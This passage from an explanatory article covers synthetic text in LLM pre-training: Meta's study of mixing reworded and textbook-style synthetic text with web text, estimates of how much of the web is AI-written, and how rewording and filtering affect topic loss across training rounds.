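Pre-training is usually quite different from these loops, because developers generate a large amount of text once and mix it with human text. Meta's study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this case by training more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages reworded as clear articles, web pages reworded as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web.

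The share of synthetic text in each training set was zero, one-third, two-thirds or 100%. The team measured the models' loss on human-written text from 14 subject areas and Wikipedia, so a model could not score well just by imitating the model that wrote the synthetic text.

With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third reworded text and two-thirds web text needed only a tenth to a fifth as many tokens to reach a given loss as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on reworded text learned no faster than those trained only on web text, so the gain depended on combining the two.

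Training on textbook chapters alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters gave a lower loss than web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mixture with two-thirds did worse than web text. According to the study, the textbook results match the pattern that model collapse theory predicts, but reworded text showed no such decline. A likely reason is that a reworded page keeps the content of the original, while the generator had to supply most of a textbook chapter from its own knowledge.

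The speed-up may be smaller in practice. Rewording a messy web page also cleans it, and developers normally filter web pages before training on them. A carefully filtered set of human pages would have been harder to beat. The advantage of synthetic text also seemed to shrink as the models grew. To predict results for larger training sets, the team fitted this formula to models with 1 billion parameters:

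loss = B/D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how quickly the loss falls, and E is the level the loss approaches. The fit used runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss of the 200-billion-token runs to within about 0.4% on average. The team then extended the fit to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the length of the longest run, where its predictions are much less certain.

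The mixtures beat web text, even though web text contained the widest range of words and was statistically closest to the test text. Still, words that were common in the tests but rare or absent in the training data raised the loss, and no training set covered them all. The study tested only one round, so it doesn't show what would happen if the resulting models wrote the next set of training pages.

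### How much of the web is AI-written?

Developers who collect web pages now get synthetic text even if they don't want it. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35% did.

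The second figure is more relevant to new text but less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these may not be typical of the web. The threshold was also low enough to include text that people wrote and then edited with AI. False positives are a smaller concern, since the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew ran a second detector from the same company on some of the pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them.

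*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of pages across the web contained AI-generated text by August 2026. The estimate is based on more than 5 million pages in several languages and corrects for detector errors. The study found more AI text in English than in other languages, so language does not explain why its estimate is higher than Pew's 10%. The two studies used different samples and may have counted lightly edited pages differently.

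Both studies found that AI text is spread unevenly across the web. In early 2026, Pew found signs of AI in 9.4% of .com pages but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. In the larger study, AI text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links. Developers who favor well-connected or institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text than they would by sampling pages at random.

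### Why a filtered mixture differs from the closed loop

Older human text is still available in Common Crawl, which goes back to 2008, so developers can accumulate data by adding new pages to those from before ChatGPT instead of replacing them. People also continue to write new text. If Pew's 35% is roughly right, less than half of new web text is synthetic, which is the range in which the Gaussian model learns at nearly full speed. The comparison is loose because web text is far more complicated than a Gaussian. The synthetic share is also rising.

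Developers can also prevent the loss of topics by having a model reword existing text. Suppose a collection of a million web pages has 1,000 about beekeeping. If a model rewords every page once, the new collection will also have about 1,000, however rarely the model would choose the subject itself. Most of the synthetic text in Arcee's 20-trillion-token mix came from rewording web pages. Letting a model choose its own subjects is much closer to the closed loop.

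Selection also brings in outside information. People decide which AI-written pages to publish, often after editing them, and developers remove spam and gibberish. But filtering can also cause narrowing. Suppose a filter accepts 60% of ordinary pages but only 30% of beekeeping pages, perhaps because their vocabulary is unusual. Beekeeping's share falls by about half. This happens only once if a developer filters human text a single time, but if each model trains only on filtered output from the previous one, the share falls to about a thousandth of its original level in ten rounds, even with unlimited samples. Keeping the unfiltered human pages lets a developer compare topic shares before and after filtering and restore what the filter removed.
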